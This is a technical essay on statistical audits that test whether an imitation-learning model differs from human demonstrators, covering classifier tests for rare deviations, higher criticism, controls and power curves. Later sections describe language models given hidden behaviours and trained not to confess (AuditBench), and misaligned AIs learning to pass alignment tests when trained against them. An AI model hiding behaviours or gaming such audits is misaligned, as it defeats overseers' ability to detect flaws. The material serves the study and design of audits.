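$$\tau(S) = \min\{P(S)(1-P(S)),\; Q(S)(1-Q(S))\}.$$

The size is 1/4 when the classifier flags half of all episodes and close to zero when it flags hardly any. The lemma says that a suitable test keeps the probabilities of a false positive and of a miss below $\delta$ if the number of held-out episodes per class is at least

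$$c\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{sep}}\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{\mathrm{sep}}\right),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. If the classifier flags half of the ordinary episodes, the separation is $e/2$ and the size is about 1/4, so the second term in the brackets dominates and the requirement grows as $1/e^2$. If it flags only the deviation, the separation is $e$, the size is zero, and the requirement grows as $1/e$.

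Since the constant is unknown, the lemma doesn't give actual sample sizes. The next table gives them for 80% power at the 5% significance level. It assumes that the classifier flags every deviation along with some share of ordinary episodes, and that the auditor compares the numbers flagged in the two samples. The last row uses the exact calculation above, and the other rows use a Normal approximation.

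| Share of ordinary episodes flagged | Separation | Held-out episodes per class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 12 million |
| 10% | 0.0009 | 1.4 million |
| 1% | 0.00099 | 130,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 19,000 |
| None | 0.001 | 6,700 |

Gerber and colleagues also prove that some classifier splits its answers evenly and still has at least half of the largest possible separation. Flagging many episodes therefore need not reduce separation much, but it adds a lot of noise. They advise looking for imbalanced classifiers with a large separation, which differs from training a classifier to make as few errors as possible.

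### Deviations that humans also show

The table also applies when the deviation is something people occasionally do. Suppose human drivers run a red light in 0.1% of episodes and the imitator does so in 0.2%. No classifier can determine whether a human or the imitator ran a particular light, so the auditor has to distinguish the two rates. The fourth row covers this case, which takes about 19,000 episodes per class instead of 6,700.

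In most cases the overlap is a matter of degree, and the auditor has to choose how strict to make the cutoff. Physicists compare cutoffs with a measure called the *significance improvement characteristic*, which *Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons* (2026) defines as the signal divided by the square root of the background after selection, relative to the same ratio before it. If a cutoff keeps a share $s$ of the deviations and a share $b$ of the human episodes, the measure is

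$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{b}}.$$

Suppose one cutoff keeps 90% of deviations and 10% of human episodes, and a stricter one keeps 50% and 1%. Dividing the share of deviations kept by the square root of the share of human episodes kept gives 2.8 for the first cutoff and 5.0 for the second. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so the stricter cutoff requires about a third as many episodes, even though it discards half of the deviations. The ratio becomes unreliable when only a handful of human episodes remain, because it relies on a Normal approximation.

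### An example with 1% contamination

Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give an example in which the cutoff decides the outcome. $P$ is a standard Normal distribution with 12 independent variables. $Q$ is the same except that 1% of its observations come from a contaminating distribution, whose mean is shifted by 3 in each of the first two variables. They trained a random forest on 10,000 observations from each distribution and tested it on another 10,000 from each:

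| Cutoff | Flagged from $P$ | Flagged from $Q$ | Accuracy | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 49.9% | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 50.3% | 0.0009 |

In an audit, the 13 would be demonstrations and the 75 would be rollouts. Accuracy hardly changes between the rows. The binomial reference would give the second row a p-value of 0.19, but it is too conservative when a classifier flags so few episodes.

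A split of 13 to 75 is much less likely than the reported p-value of 0.0009. If each of the 88 flagged observations were equally likely to come from either sample, the probability that 75 or more came from $Q$ would be about 5 in a trillion. The reported p-value is almost certainly the lowest that the number of shuffles allowed. For example, 1,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, or 0.000999, which may have been truncated to 0.0009. The exact calculation is a better way for an auditor to judge how strong such evidence is, and it is easy once the classifier is fixed.

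A cutoff of 0.5 can reveal the difference if the classifier's scores are accurate enough. With that cutoff, the best possible classifier for this problem would flag about 170 of the 10,000 observations from $P$ and 266 from $Q$, a difference of 4.7 standard deviations. The random forest failed at 0.5 because errors in its scores pushed nearly half of the ordinary observations above the cutoff, whereas few scored above 0.7.

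### Lower confidence bounds on TV

A p-value doesn't say how large the difference is, so Michel and Näf construct lower bounds on TV that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their simpler bound fixes the cutoff at 1/2. If the classifier is right on a share $A_0$ of the held-out demonstrations and $A_1$ of the rollouts, the bound is

$$A_0 + A_1 - 1 - z\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of $A_0 + A_1$ and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In the example, $A_0 + A_1 - 1$ is already negative, so the bound is zero. The same formula with a cutoff of 0.7, fixed in advance, would have given 0.0062 − 0.0015 = 0.0047.

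Their second bound is adaptive, meaning that it considers every cutoff at once. It works roughly as follows:

1. Sort all held-out episodes by score, from most human-like to most imitator-like.
2. At each position in the order, count the demonstrations so far. If $P = Q$, this is like drawing cards from a shuffled pack, so the count should stay close to its expected value.
3. Pick a candidate value for TV. It limits how many episodes can come from the parts of $P$ and $Q$ that do not overlap.
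4. Assume the worst case, in which all of these episodes sit at the two ends of the order, and treat the rest as shuffled. This gives an upper limit for the count at every position.
5. Report the smallest candidate for which the observed count never exceeds its limit.

In the example, the adaptive bound is 0.0022, so it detects a difference that the fixed bound misses. The mixture formula gives the true TV distance between $P$ and $Q$ directly, although Michel and Näf call it difficult to determine in this case. The TV distance between the ordinary and contaminating distributions is 0.966, and the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 1% of that, or 0.0097. The adaptive bound is valid but is less than a quarter of the true distance.

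The smallest TV that each bound can detect shrinks as the total number of episodes $N$ grows. For a common difference, such as a slight preference for left turns, this limit is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ whichever cutoff the auditor uses. For rare deviations, it can be as low as about $1/N$. The adaptive bound always achieves the best rate possible with any choice of cutoffs, while the fixed bound does so only when 1/2 is a good cutoff.

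In their Example 2, one distribution is a contaminated version of the other, and the contamination never overlaps with ordinary behaviour. A cutoff of 1/2 does no harm there, and both bounds attain the rate $1/N$, because the example assumes the ideal classifier. That classifier gives all ordinary episodes the same score, slightly to one side of 1/2, so it flags only the contamination.

Their Example 3 adds a minute difference in ordinary behaviour. In driving, for example, an imitator might turn left in 50.0001% of ordinary episodes while humans turn left in 49.9999%. The ideal classifier then labels every episode with a left turn "imitator", because an imitator is slightly more likely to have made the turn, and this splits the ordinary episodes in half. The noise from this split hides the rare deviations, and the fixed bound weakens to the rate $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the adaptive bound keeps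 the rate $1/N$. Real imitators surely have many such minute differences, and real classifiers make errors, so a fixed cutoff of 1/2 is a poor choice for detecting rare deviations in practice.

### Higher criticism

The idea of searching over cutoffs comes from *higher criticism*. John Tukey introduced the term with a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this test from the 5% level to all levels in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reviews the method.

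To apply it in an audit, give each held-out rollout its own p-value, namely the share of held-out demonstrations that score at least as high. If $P = Q$, about 5% of the $N$ rollouts should have p-values below 0.05, about 1% below 0.01, and so on. Let $F_\alpha$ be the actual share at or below $\alpha$. The higher criticism statistic is the largest excess in standard deviations,

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{\alpha \le 1/2} \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(F_\alpha - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

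Suppose the auditor has 100,000 held-out rollouts, knows the distribution of human scores precisely, and has a classifier that ranks every deviation above all ordinary episodes. At $e = 0.001$, the expected numbers are:

| Level $\alpha$ | Rollouts at or below it if $P = Q$ | Rollouts at or below it here | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 50,050 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 5,095 | 1.4 |
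| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 10.0 |

All four rows contain nearly all of the same 100 deviations. Only the amount of ordinary behaviour around them changes. By taking the maximum, the auditor can find the right row without knowing $e$ in advance.

Donoho and Jin also calculate when detection is possible at all. In their model, ordinary scores follow a standard Normal distribution and the scores of deviant rollouts follow the same distribution shifted up by $\mu$. They write the rarity and the strength of the deviation in terms of $N$:

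$$e = N^{-\vartheta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r \ln N}.$$

For large $N$, detection is possible if $r$ exceeds a boundary $\rho(\vartheta)$, where

$$\rho(\vartheta) = \begin{cases} \vartheta - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < \vartheta \le \tfrac{3}{4}, \\ \bigl(1 - \sqrt{1-\vartheta}\bigr)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4} < \vartheta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Above the boundary, the error rates of the higher criticism test go to zero. Below it, no test does meaningfully better than guessing, even one designed with full knowledge of $e$ and $\mu$. For $e = 0.001$ the formula gives:

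| Held-out rollouts | Smallest detectable shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 |

These values are only a rough guide, because the theory describes the limit as samples grow infinitely large. The boundary reaches zero near a million rollouts, which is about where comparing the two samples' average scores also starts to work. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) states the same boundary in reverse, as the rarest deviation of a given strength that a test can detect. With 100,000 rollouts and a shift of 2 standard deviations, this is about one rollout in 2,300.

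In a simulation by Donoho and Jin with a million observations, $e = 0.001$ and a shift of 2, the statistic clearly separated contaminated samples from clean ones over 100 repetitions. At that shift, about one ordinary observation in 44 scores as high as the average deviant one, so nobody could pick out the deviant observations individually.

### The cost of searching many cutoffs

An auditor who tries many cutoffs is more likely to find an excess by chance. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. They distinguish the local p-value, for one cutoff or hypothesis, from the global p-value, which accounts for all those tried.

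At the 5% level, a test at a single fixed cutoff requires an excess of 1.645 standard deviations, and higher criticism requires moderately more. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, a version that ignores p-values below $1/N$ required about 3.2 with 1,000 observations and 3.3 with 125,000. They often recommend this version because the few smallest p-values behave erratically. Including these p-values raises the threshold at the 0.1% level from about 5 to about 30.

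With a classifier that flags only the deviation, an auditor could instead test 20 cutoffs at a level of 0.0025 each. This raises the number of flagged rollouts needed from five to nine, and the number of held-out episodes per class from about 6,700 to about 11,400. The 70% increase in episodes is worthwhile when a badly placed cutoff can multiply the requirement by hundreds.

In a real audit, the thresholds from Donoho and Jin's simulations are only approximate, because the auditor compares all rollouts with the same limited set of demonstrations. A permutation test solves this if the auditor repeats the whole search on each shuffle, since the p-value then accounts for the search.

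An auditor could instead test only a few cutoffs. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), a search for new particles in data from the ATLAS detector at CERN, used two, which kept the 10% and the 2% of events with the highest classifier scores. The physicists chose them to cover a wide range of signals while leaving enough events for the later statistical analysis. An auditor could also use part of the training data to choose one cutoff, and then test only that one.

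### Learning the deviation

So far we have assumed that the classifier recognises the deviation perfectly, but it must first learn to do so, which is often the hardest requirement. At $e = 0.001$, a training set of 6,700 rollouts contains about seven deviations. A flexible classifier can find many patterns that distinguish these seven rollouts from the rest only by chance.

Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests*. They used simulated collisions in which the signal was the Higgs boson. They trained a random forest to separate about 20,000 background events from about 20,000 "experimental" events (background with some signal mixed in), then ran the test on another 20,000 of each. The next table gives the power of two AUC tests at the 5% level. The first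 shuffles the held-out labels. The second retrains the forest for every shuffle and uses all the data for both training and testing.

| Share of signal | Held-out AUC | AUC with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 100% |
| 7% | 68% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 56% |
| 3% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0% | 2% | 4% |

Each figure comes from 50 random data sets, so differences of a few points mean little. With a 1% signal, the held-out sample still contains about 200 signal events. That would be plenty if they were easy to tell from background events, but the two look much alike, and the forest had to learn the difference from another 200 or so unlabelled Higgs events.

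The researchers then repeated the test on larger samples, using statistical models fitted to the events to generate up to 2 million events per sample. The test now had good power for a signal of 0.5%, which is close to the Higgs boson's true share of 0.35% in this type of collision, but it still had no power for a signal of 0.1%. So at $e = 0.001$, 6,700 held-out episodes per class can be enough if the classifier recognises the deviation perfectly, but millions may not be enough if the deviation is subtle and the classifier has to learn it.

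If an auditor has a particular deviation in mind, a detector trained on labelled examples of it can be much more sensitive than a general classifier. Chakravarti and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled signal events, and one test using it detected a 3% signal in 80% of runs, though it also gave false alarms in 12% of runs with no signal. But when they changed a single variable of the signal in the experimental data and not in the labelled examples, no test that relied on those examples detected it in more than 10% of runs, however strong the signal was. The AUC tests that didn't use labelled examples detected a 5% signal in at least 78% of runs. A detector for one deviation is therefore a useful addition to a general classifier but can't replace it.

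The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on more rollouts. A hundred thousand rollouts contain about 100 deviations. The classifier still needs enough training demonstrations to learn what ordinary human variation looks like.

Another remedy is to learn only what is normal. *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a classifier, using simulated collisions for a planned accelerator. With one signal event per 100 background events and a perfect background sample, the classifier raised the expected significance of a new particle from about 1 standard deviation to about 10. When signal events were much rarer, the classifier had too few to learn from. The alternative was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each event and tries to reconstruct it. Badly reconstructed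 events were treated as suspicious. With one signal event per 100 background events, the autoencoder only about doubled the significance, but its ability to separate signal from background changed little as the signal became rarer.

In an audit, the autoencoder would train only on demonstrations, so it needs no examples of the deviation. The auditor then scores the held-out rollouts and a separate set of demonstrations by their reconstruction error and counts how many of each exceed a strict cutoff. This second set must exclude the training demonstrations because the autoencoder reconstructs those unusually well.

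Autoencoders tend to miss deviations that are simple. Athanasakos and colleagues also trained theirs on signal events with 1% background mixed in, and the rare background events did not stand out. Amram and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in other collider studies and attribute it to a bias towards complex events, which are harder to compress. A car that stops dead in the middle of an empty motorway may be very easy to reconstruct, so an autoencoder could miss it. Methods that look for improbable episodes also depend on how the data are represented, because stretching or squeezing a variable changes which values look rare. Such changes don't affect the ratio of two probabilities, which a classifier estimates, and this is a reason to run one as well.

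At small $e$, errors in the human sample become a serious competitor. Athanasakos and colleagues write the ratio that the ideal classifier learns in a form equivalent to

$$\frac{1 + e\,(R/P - 1)}{1 + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the relative error in the reference sample for a given kind of episode. As $e$ shrinks, the numerator approaches 1, and the classifier increasingly learns the errors. Suppose the logging software corrupts 1% of demonstrations in a recognisable way. This difference is ten times as common as the deviation, and the classifier will probably learn it first. More data won't help, since it makes both differences easier to detect. Matching the interfaces and recording software is therefore even more important for rare deviations than for common ones.

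The evidence may also be sparse within an episode. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) studies classification with a very large number of features, only a tiny fraction of them informative, and finds a boundary like that of higher criticism. Below the boundary, where the useful features are too rare and too weak for the amount of training data, no classifier can beat chance. Above it, a simple classifier succeeds if higher criticism is first used to select the features. The paper models rare features rather than rare episodes, but an audit of long recordings may face both problems.

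No test can have power against every possible deviation, so Amram and colleagues recommend using several methods with different assumptions. The auditor then has to divide the significance level among them.

### Making the deviation more common

Because the required sample size grows at least as fast as $1/e$, raising $e$ is often easier than collecting more data. Physicists routinely do this before testing. Chakravarti and colleagues describe selection cuts, which discard the kinds of collision believed to contain no signal, for example by keeping only events whose particles have a large momentum perpendicular to the beam.

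An auditor can make a rare deviation more frequent by choosing the situations in which episodes take place. Suppose the imitator deviates only in fog, 1% of ordinary episodes are foggy, and the deviation appears in a tenth of those. Then $e = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ across ordinary episodes, but $e = 0.1$ in an audit conducted entirely in fog. At the higher rate, 29 rollouts give a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, and about 66 held-out episodes per class are enough for 80% power with a classifier that flags only the deviation. The demonstrations have to come from fog too, or the classifier will distinguish the two classes by their weather.

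This relies on a guess about where the deviation occurs. If it occurs at roundabouts, an audit in fog may be no more sensitive than an ordinary one, and discarding everything except foggy motorways would reduce $e$ to zero. The auditor can reduce this risk by testing several situations. Testing ten of them separately at a level of 0.005 each takes about 100 held-out episodes per class in each situation, or 1,000 in total, still far below 6,700. Training the classifiers takes additional episodes in every situation.

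*Importance sampling* is a more flexible version. The auditor changes the probabilities of the situations instead of fixing them, and weights each episode by its ordinary probability divided by its new one. If half of the audit's episodes are foggy, a foggy episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a clear one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The deviation then appears in 5% of rollouts, and multiplying by the weight of 0.02 recovers the ordinary rate of 0.001.

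The auditor needs the weights only to estimate how often the deviation would occur under ordinary conditions. The test works without them because the human and the imitator face the same altered mix of situations. For the estimate, the auditor has to know how probable each situation is in both the ordinary and the altered mix, and the altered mix has to include every situation that ordinarily occurs.

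Altering the imitator's own choices, for instance by making it pick unlikely actions more often, is riskier. The demonstrators don't change in the same way, so even a perfect imitator would fail an unweighted test. Weights can correct for this in principle, but an episode's weight is the product of one ratio for every action in it. If each of 1,000 actions has a ratio of 1.01, the episode has a weight of about 21,000, and a few such episodes can determine the result. Changing the weather or traffic at the start of an episode is much safer because it requires only one ratio per episode.

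## Checking that the audit could have found a difference

When an audit finds no significant difference, the imitator may be close to its demonstrators or, as Bansal and colleagues also point out, the classifier may be too weak to tell them apart. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can run the same procedure on a *negative control*, which is a pair of samples known not to differ, and a *positive control*, which is a pair known to differ.

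### Human against human

The basic negative control works like this:

1. Divide the demonstrators at random into two groups, keeping each person's episodes together.
2. Label one of the groups "imitator".
3. Within each group, assign some people to the training data and the rest to the held-out data.
4. Train a new classifier and compute the p-value exactly as in the real audit.
5. Repeat with new random divisions.

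At the 5% level, about one run in 20 should report a difference. If four out of 20 do, something is probably wrong, because a valid test would produce four or more only 1.6% of the time. (This treats the runs as independent, which is only roughly true because they reuse the same people.)

A common mistake is to compute the p-value as if each person's episodes were independent. Suppose each person contributes 100 held-out episodes, with a correlation of 0.05 between them. A binomial test at the 5% level then rejects the null hypothesis in about 25% of human-against-human comparisons. If accuracy in these comparisons is repeatedly far above 50%, the cause is more likely a leak. The same people may appear in both the training and the held-out data, or the program may pass the classifier something that reveals the label, such as a file number.

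Randomly dividing the demonstrations into two groups can't reveal differences between how the humans and the imitator were recorded, because the same equipment recorded both groups. But the auditor can instead divide the demonstrations by date or site. If drivers recorded in March differ from those recorded in June, the demonstrations don't come from a single distribution, and the auditor can compare the size of that difference with the imitator's difference from the humans. Comparing the imitator with itself is another control that takes little effort, and it can expose rollouts that depend on one another.

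A classifier that guesses at random passes all of these controls, so the auditor needs positive controls as well.

### An early version: evaluator reliability error

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, used both kinds of control. They trained a system to continue dialogues from film subtitles, then trained separate classifiers, which they called evaluators, to distinguish its replies from human ones. An evaluator that answers at random would make any dialogue system look perfect, so they gave each evaluator four tasks with known answers:

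| First class | Second class | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with each reply replaced by the line after it | 100% |

The *evaluator reliability error* is the average gap between the actual and expected results on the four tasks. Lower is better:

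| Evaluator | Error |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine using single words | 0.232 |
| Neural network that joins up representations of the sentences | 0.209 |
| Neural network that encodes each sentence, then the sequence of sentences | 0.193 |
| Support vector machine using words, features from the network above, and likelihoods | 0.152 |

These numbers are worse than they look. Random guessing gives gaps of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for an error of 0.25, so the word-based evaluator was barely better than a coin. If the best evaluator was exactly at chance on the first two tasks, its average accuracy on the other two was only about 70%. (A perfect score may be out of reach, because a random line sometimes makes a plausible reply.)

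For their main results, Li and colleagues used the third evaluator, which is simpler to train as a whole. It was over 90% accurate against most versions of the dialogue system, but only 63% accurate when the system sampled its replies at random from its own probabilities. On inspection, some of the sampled replies were incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether a classifier could tell machine replies from randomly chosen human ones. Its accuracy was 68% for the sampled replies and at least 88% for the other versions. The evaluator was probably poor at judging whether a reply fits its context, which helped a system with irrelevant replies.

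An auditor should report the four results separately, because the average mixes two faults. An accuracy of 60% when comparing humans with humans suggests a leak, and 90% on a positive control is only a slight weakness, but each adds the same amount to the error. The positive controls also both alter every dialogue, so they don't show whether the audit can detect rare deviations.

### Earlier checkpoints and simpler imitators

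Developers usually save copies of an imitator, called checkpoints, during training. Early checkpoints make good positive controls because they have the kind of flaws that imitation learning produces. If the audit can't distinguish humans from an imitator that has completed a tenth of its training, a null result for the finished imitator is little evidence that it matches humans.

A deliberately simple imitator can test whether the classifier misses a particular kind of difference. For example, an imitator that considers only the current situation won't alternate left and right turns as a person might, so testing the classifier on it shows whether the classifier uses patterns over time.

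A model fitted to finite data is never exact, so the size of the imitator's training set also gives a rough idea of when to expect the test to find a difference. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, fitted a Normal distribution to samples from a standard Normal distribution. The model had the right form, with only a mean and a standard deviation to estimate. Their test still rejected it once the test sample was larger than the training sample, whether the model had trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points.

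If an imitator trained on 10,000 demonstrations passes an audit with 100,000 held-out ones, the auditor should suspect that the classifier is too weak to detect a difference. A failure at that sample size may reflect only the limited training data. However, few audits will have that many held-out demonstrations.

### Planted deviations and the power curve

Nobody knows exactly how far an early checkpoint is from the humans, so checkpoints can't show how small a difference the audit would detect. For that, the auditor plants a deviation of known frequency $e$:

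1. Divide the demonstrators into two groups, as in the negative control.
2. In one group, replace each episode with a deviant one with probability $e$.
3. Run the whole audit, including training, and record whether it reports a difference.
4. Repeat with new divisions and new deviant episodes.
5. Do the same at other frequencies, including zero.

The *power curve* shows the share of runs that report a difference at each value of $e$. Its value at $e = 0$ is the false positive rate, which the negative control has already measured. The sample sizes must match those of the real audit. Planting deviations in the rollouts and comparing those rollouts with demonstrations would overstate the power, because any real difference between the imitator and humans would also help the classifier.

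In step 2, chance should determine the number of deviant episodes, as it would in reality. Suppose the classifier flags only the deviation, and five flagged episodes are enough for significance. If the auditor always plants exactly five among 1,000 held-out episodes, the audit always succeeds. If each episode is deviant with probability 0.5%, it succeeds only 56% of the time. The full curve for this ideal classifier, with 1,000 held-out episodes per class, is:

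| Frequency of deviation | Expected number held out | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7% | 7 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.97 |

Now suppose the auditor measures the power of a real classifier with these sample sizes, running 20 audits at each of two frequencies. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals:

| Planted frequency | Audits reporting a difference | Estimated power | 95% interval |
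|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.32 |

The audit usually detects the 1% deviation, but it might miss it as often as one time in three. For the 0.1% deviation, the two detections are no evidence of any power, because a test unaffected by the deviation, with a false positive rate of 5%, would report a difference in two or more of 20 runs 26% of the time. The auditor needs more episodes. A better classifier wouldn't help much, since even the ideal one has a power of 0.004 at this deviation.

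More runs would narrow the intervals. With 180 detections in 200 runs, the interval is about 0.85 to 0.94. But the runs share the same demonstrators, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the binomial formula gives.

Training a classifier 200 times at each of many frequencies takes a lot of computation. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) describes a search that needs less. The first step is to find the test's threshold by comparing a reference distribution with itself many times. The search then distorts one sample by an adjustable amount, runs the test 100 times, and checks whether the average result is above or below the threshold. It repeatedly halves the range of possible distortions to find the smallest detectable one. A test typically detects a distortion of that size only about half the time, so an auditor who wants 80% power needs a somewhat larger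 one.

One of their seven distortions shuffles the values of each variable between observations. This weakens the correlations between variables but leaves each variable's distribution unchanged. An auditor could do something similar by joining the first half of one driving episode to the second half of another. Individual actions would be as frequent as before, so only a classifier that relates distant parts of an episode could detect the change. The join must not be visible, or the classifier will just detect a jump in the car's position.

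If demonstrations are scarce, the auditor can compare ordinary rollouts with rollouts from a deliberately altered copy of the imitator. If the action probabilities of both versions are available, the auditor can also calculate the likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test possible. Grossi and colleagues use this test as a benchmark whenever they know both distributions. If the classifier has much less power than this test, the classifier is limiting the audit.

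### Planted flaws in recent audits

Researchers now plant flaws in language models on a large scale, but in most of these audits an investigator tries to identify the flaw rather than test whether two samples differ. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

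The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had also been trained not to confess by a more effective method.

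The results also differed widely between behaviours. Overall, the agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs with transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model, and in 35.5% without them. But the transcripts raised its success at detecting excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, and lowered its success at detecting a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor therefore needs a separate power curve for each kind of deviation.

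The auditor must also check that the planted flaw is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than an unaltered model, by a margin whose 95% lower bound exceeded 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Finding nothing in the other six would have been weak evidence against an audit.

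### Choosing the classifier

If the audit misses a planted deviation that appears often in the data, the auditor should try another classifier, chosen without looking at the held-out results. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, go further and choose their classifier's settings using only reference data. In an audit, the reference data would be the demonstrations, so the choice of settings could not favour either verdict on the imitator.

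The auditor may also tune a classifier on planted deviations, but should then measure its power on different ones. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models covering six of the 14 behaviours.

Different architectures miss different things, so it makes sense to run several. If the auditor tests five classifiers on the held-out data, a simple correction for multiple testing is to run each test at the 1% level. For a common difference, this raises the number of episodes needed for 80% power by about 62%. Running all five is worthwhile if the best one has an advantage at least 27% larger than that of the classifier the auditor would otherwise have used.

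A permutation test can be less strict if the auditor takes the smallest of the five p-values on every shuffle, as with a search over cutoffs. If the classifiers largely agree, the correction is small. The auditor can also average the five scores for each episode and test the average once. This requires no correction but may weaken the evidence if only one classifier detects a difference.

A planted deviation can also show whether a pretrained network's features omit a detail that matters. If the auditor delays braking by a tenth of a second in some episodes and the classifier never detects the delay, the features are probably too coarse.

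An auditor with access to the imitator can give the classifier further inputs. Li and colleagues' most reliable evaluator used the likelihood of each reply given the preceding dialogue, and of the dialogue given the reply. An auditor can run every episode, human or not, through the imitator and record the probabilities it assigns to the actions, or its activations (the values of its internal units). Because these are calculated from the episode, they add no information about its origin, but they may make a difference much easier to learn. The auditor must calculate them in the same way for both samples.

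The evidence on activations is mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read or modified activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

### What planted deviations miss

A power curve measures power only against what the auditor thought of.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models that had been trained further on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model on the first few words of unrelated text and compared its activations from before and after this training. The differences alone revealed the topic. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good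 at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the models sometimes learned the intended content less well. An audit that uses activations could therefore detect planted flaws very well and still miss a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

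Planted episodes can have similar artefacts. If a script drives the car through the red lights, the classifier may learn to recognise the script's unusually smooth steering. To check, the auditor can have the same script drive some episodes without running a red light. If the classifier flags those too, the measured power is too high.

It helps if someone other than the auditor designs the deviations and doesn't reveal them until the audit is over. The auditor can also mix rollouts from an early checkpoint into the human sample at several known frequencies, which gives a power curve for flaws that arose naturally. Neither method shows whether the audit would detect flaws that nobody has imagined and that haven't appeared in any checkpoint.

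### Selecting imitators until one passes

Good controls can't prevent an audit from being used as a training signal. If developers audit one checkpoint after another until one passes, the audit's classifier has become a training discriminator, although it gives much less feedback than a discriminator used at every update.

Suppose the classifier distinguishes each of ten checkpoints from humans with a true accuracy of 53%. With 1,000 held-out episodes, an audit detects the difference for a given checkpoint with probability 0.60. If each audit uses new episodes, at least one checkpoint passes with probability $1 - 0.60^{10}$, or 99.4%. The developers can release that checkpoint with a null result, although it is no better than the other nine.

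In this example the checkpoint passed by chance, so repeating the audit on new episodes would again have a 0.60 probability of detecting its flaws. If it had passed because the classifier could not detect those flaws, new episodes would not help, and the auditor would need a different classifier.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that selection is still far safer than direct training. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, and a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to fool, so training against it would probably just teach misaligned AIs to pass, and only 10% of the AIs that pass would be aligned. If the developers instead discard each AI that fails and start again with another method, half of those that pass are aligned, because 9% of attempts produce an aligned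 AI that passes and 9% produce a misaligned AI that passes.

According to the post, the 50% figure holds only if the attempts are independent draws. Developers who study each failure and adjust the next attempt search more effectively than they would with independent draws, and can overfit to the test. One commenter objected that the methods may all work or all fail together. If none of them works, the developers will still get a pass after ten attempts on average, and the AI that passes will be misaligned. A long run of failures should therefore reduce confidence in the eventual pass, so developers should disclose every attempt.

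A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that how well alignment can be measured depends on what developers leave out of training. In an audit, this means keeping some classifiers and some demonstrations out of training. Developers can use one classifier freely to find and fix flaws, while the auditor keeps another, with a different architecture and different inputs, for the final decision.

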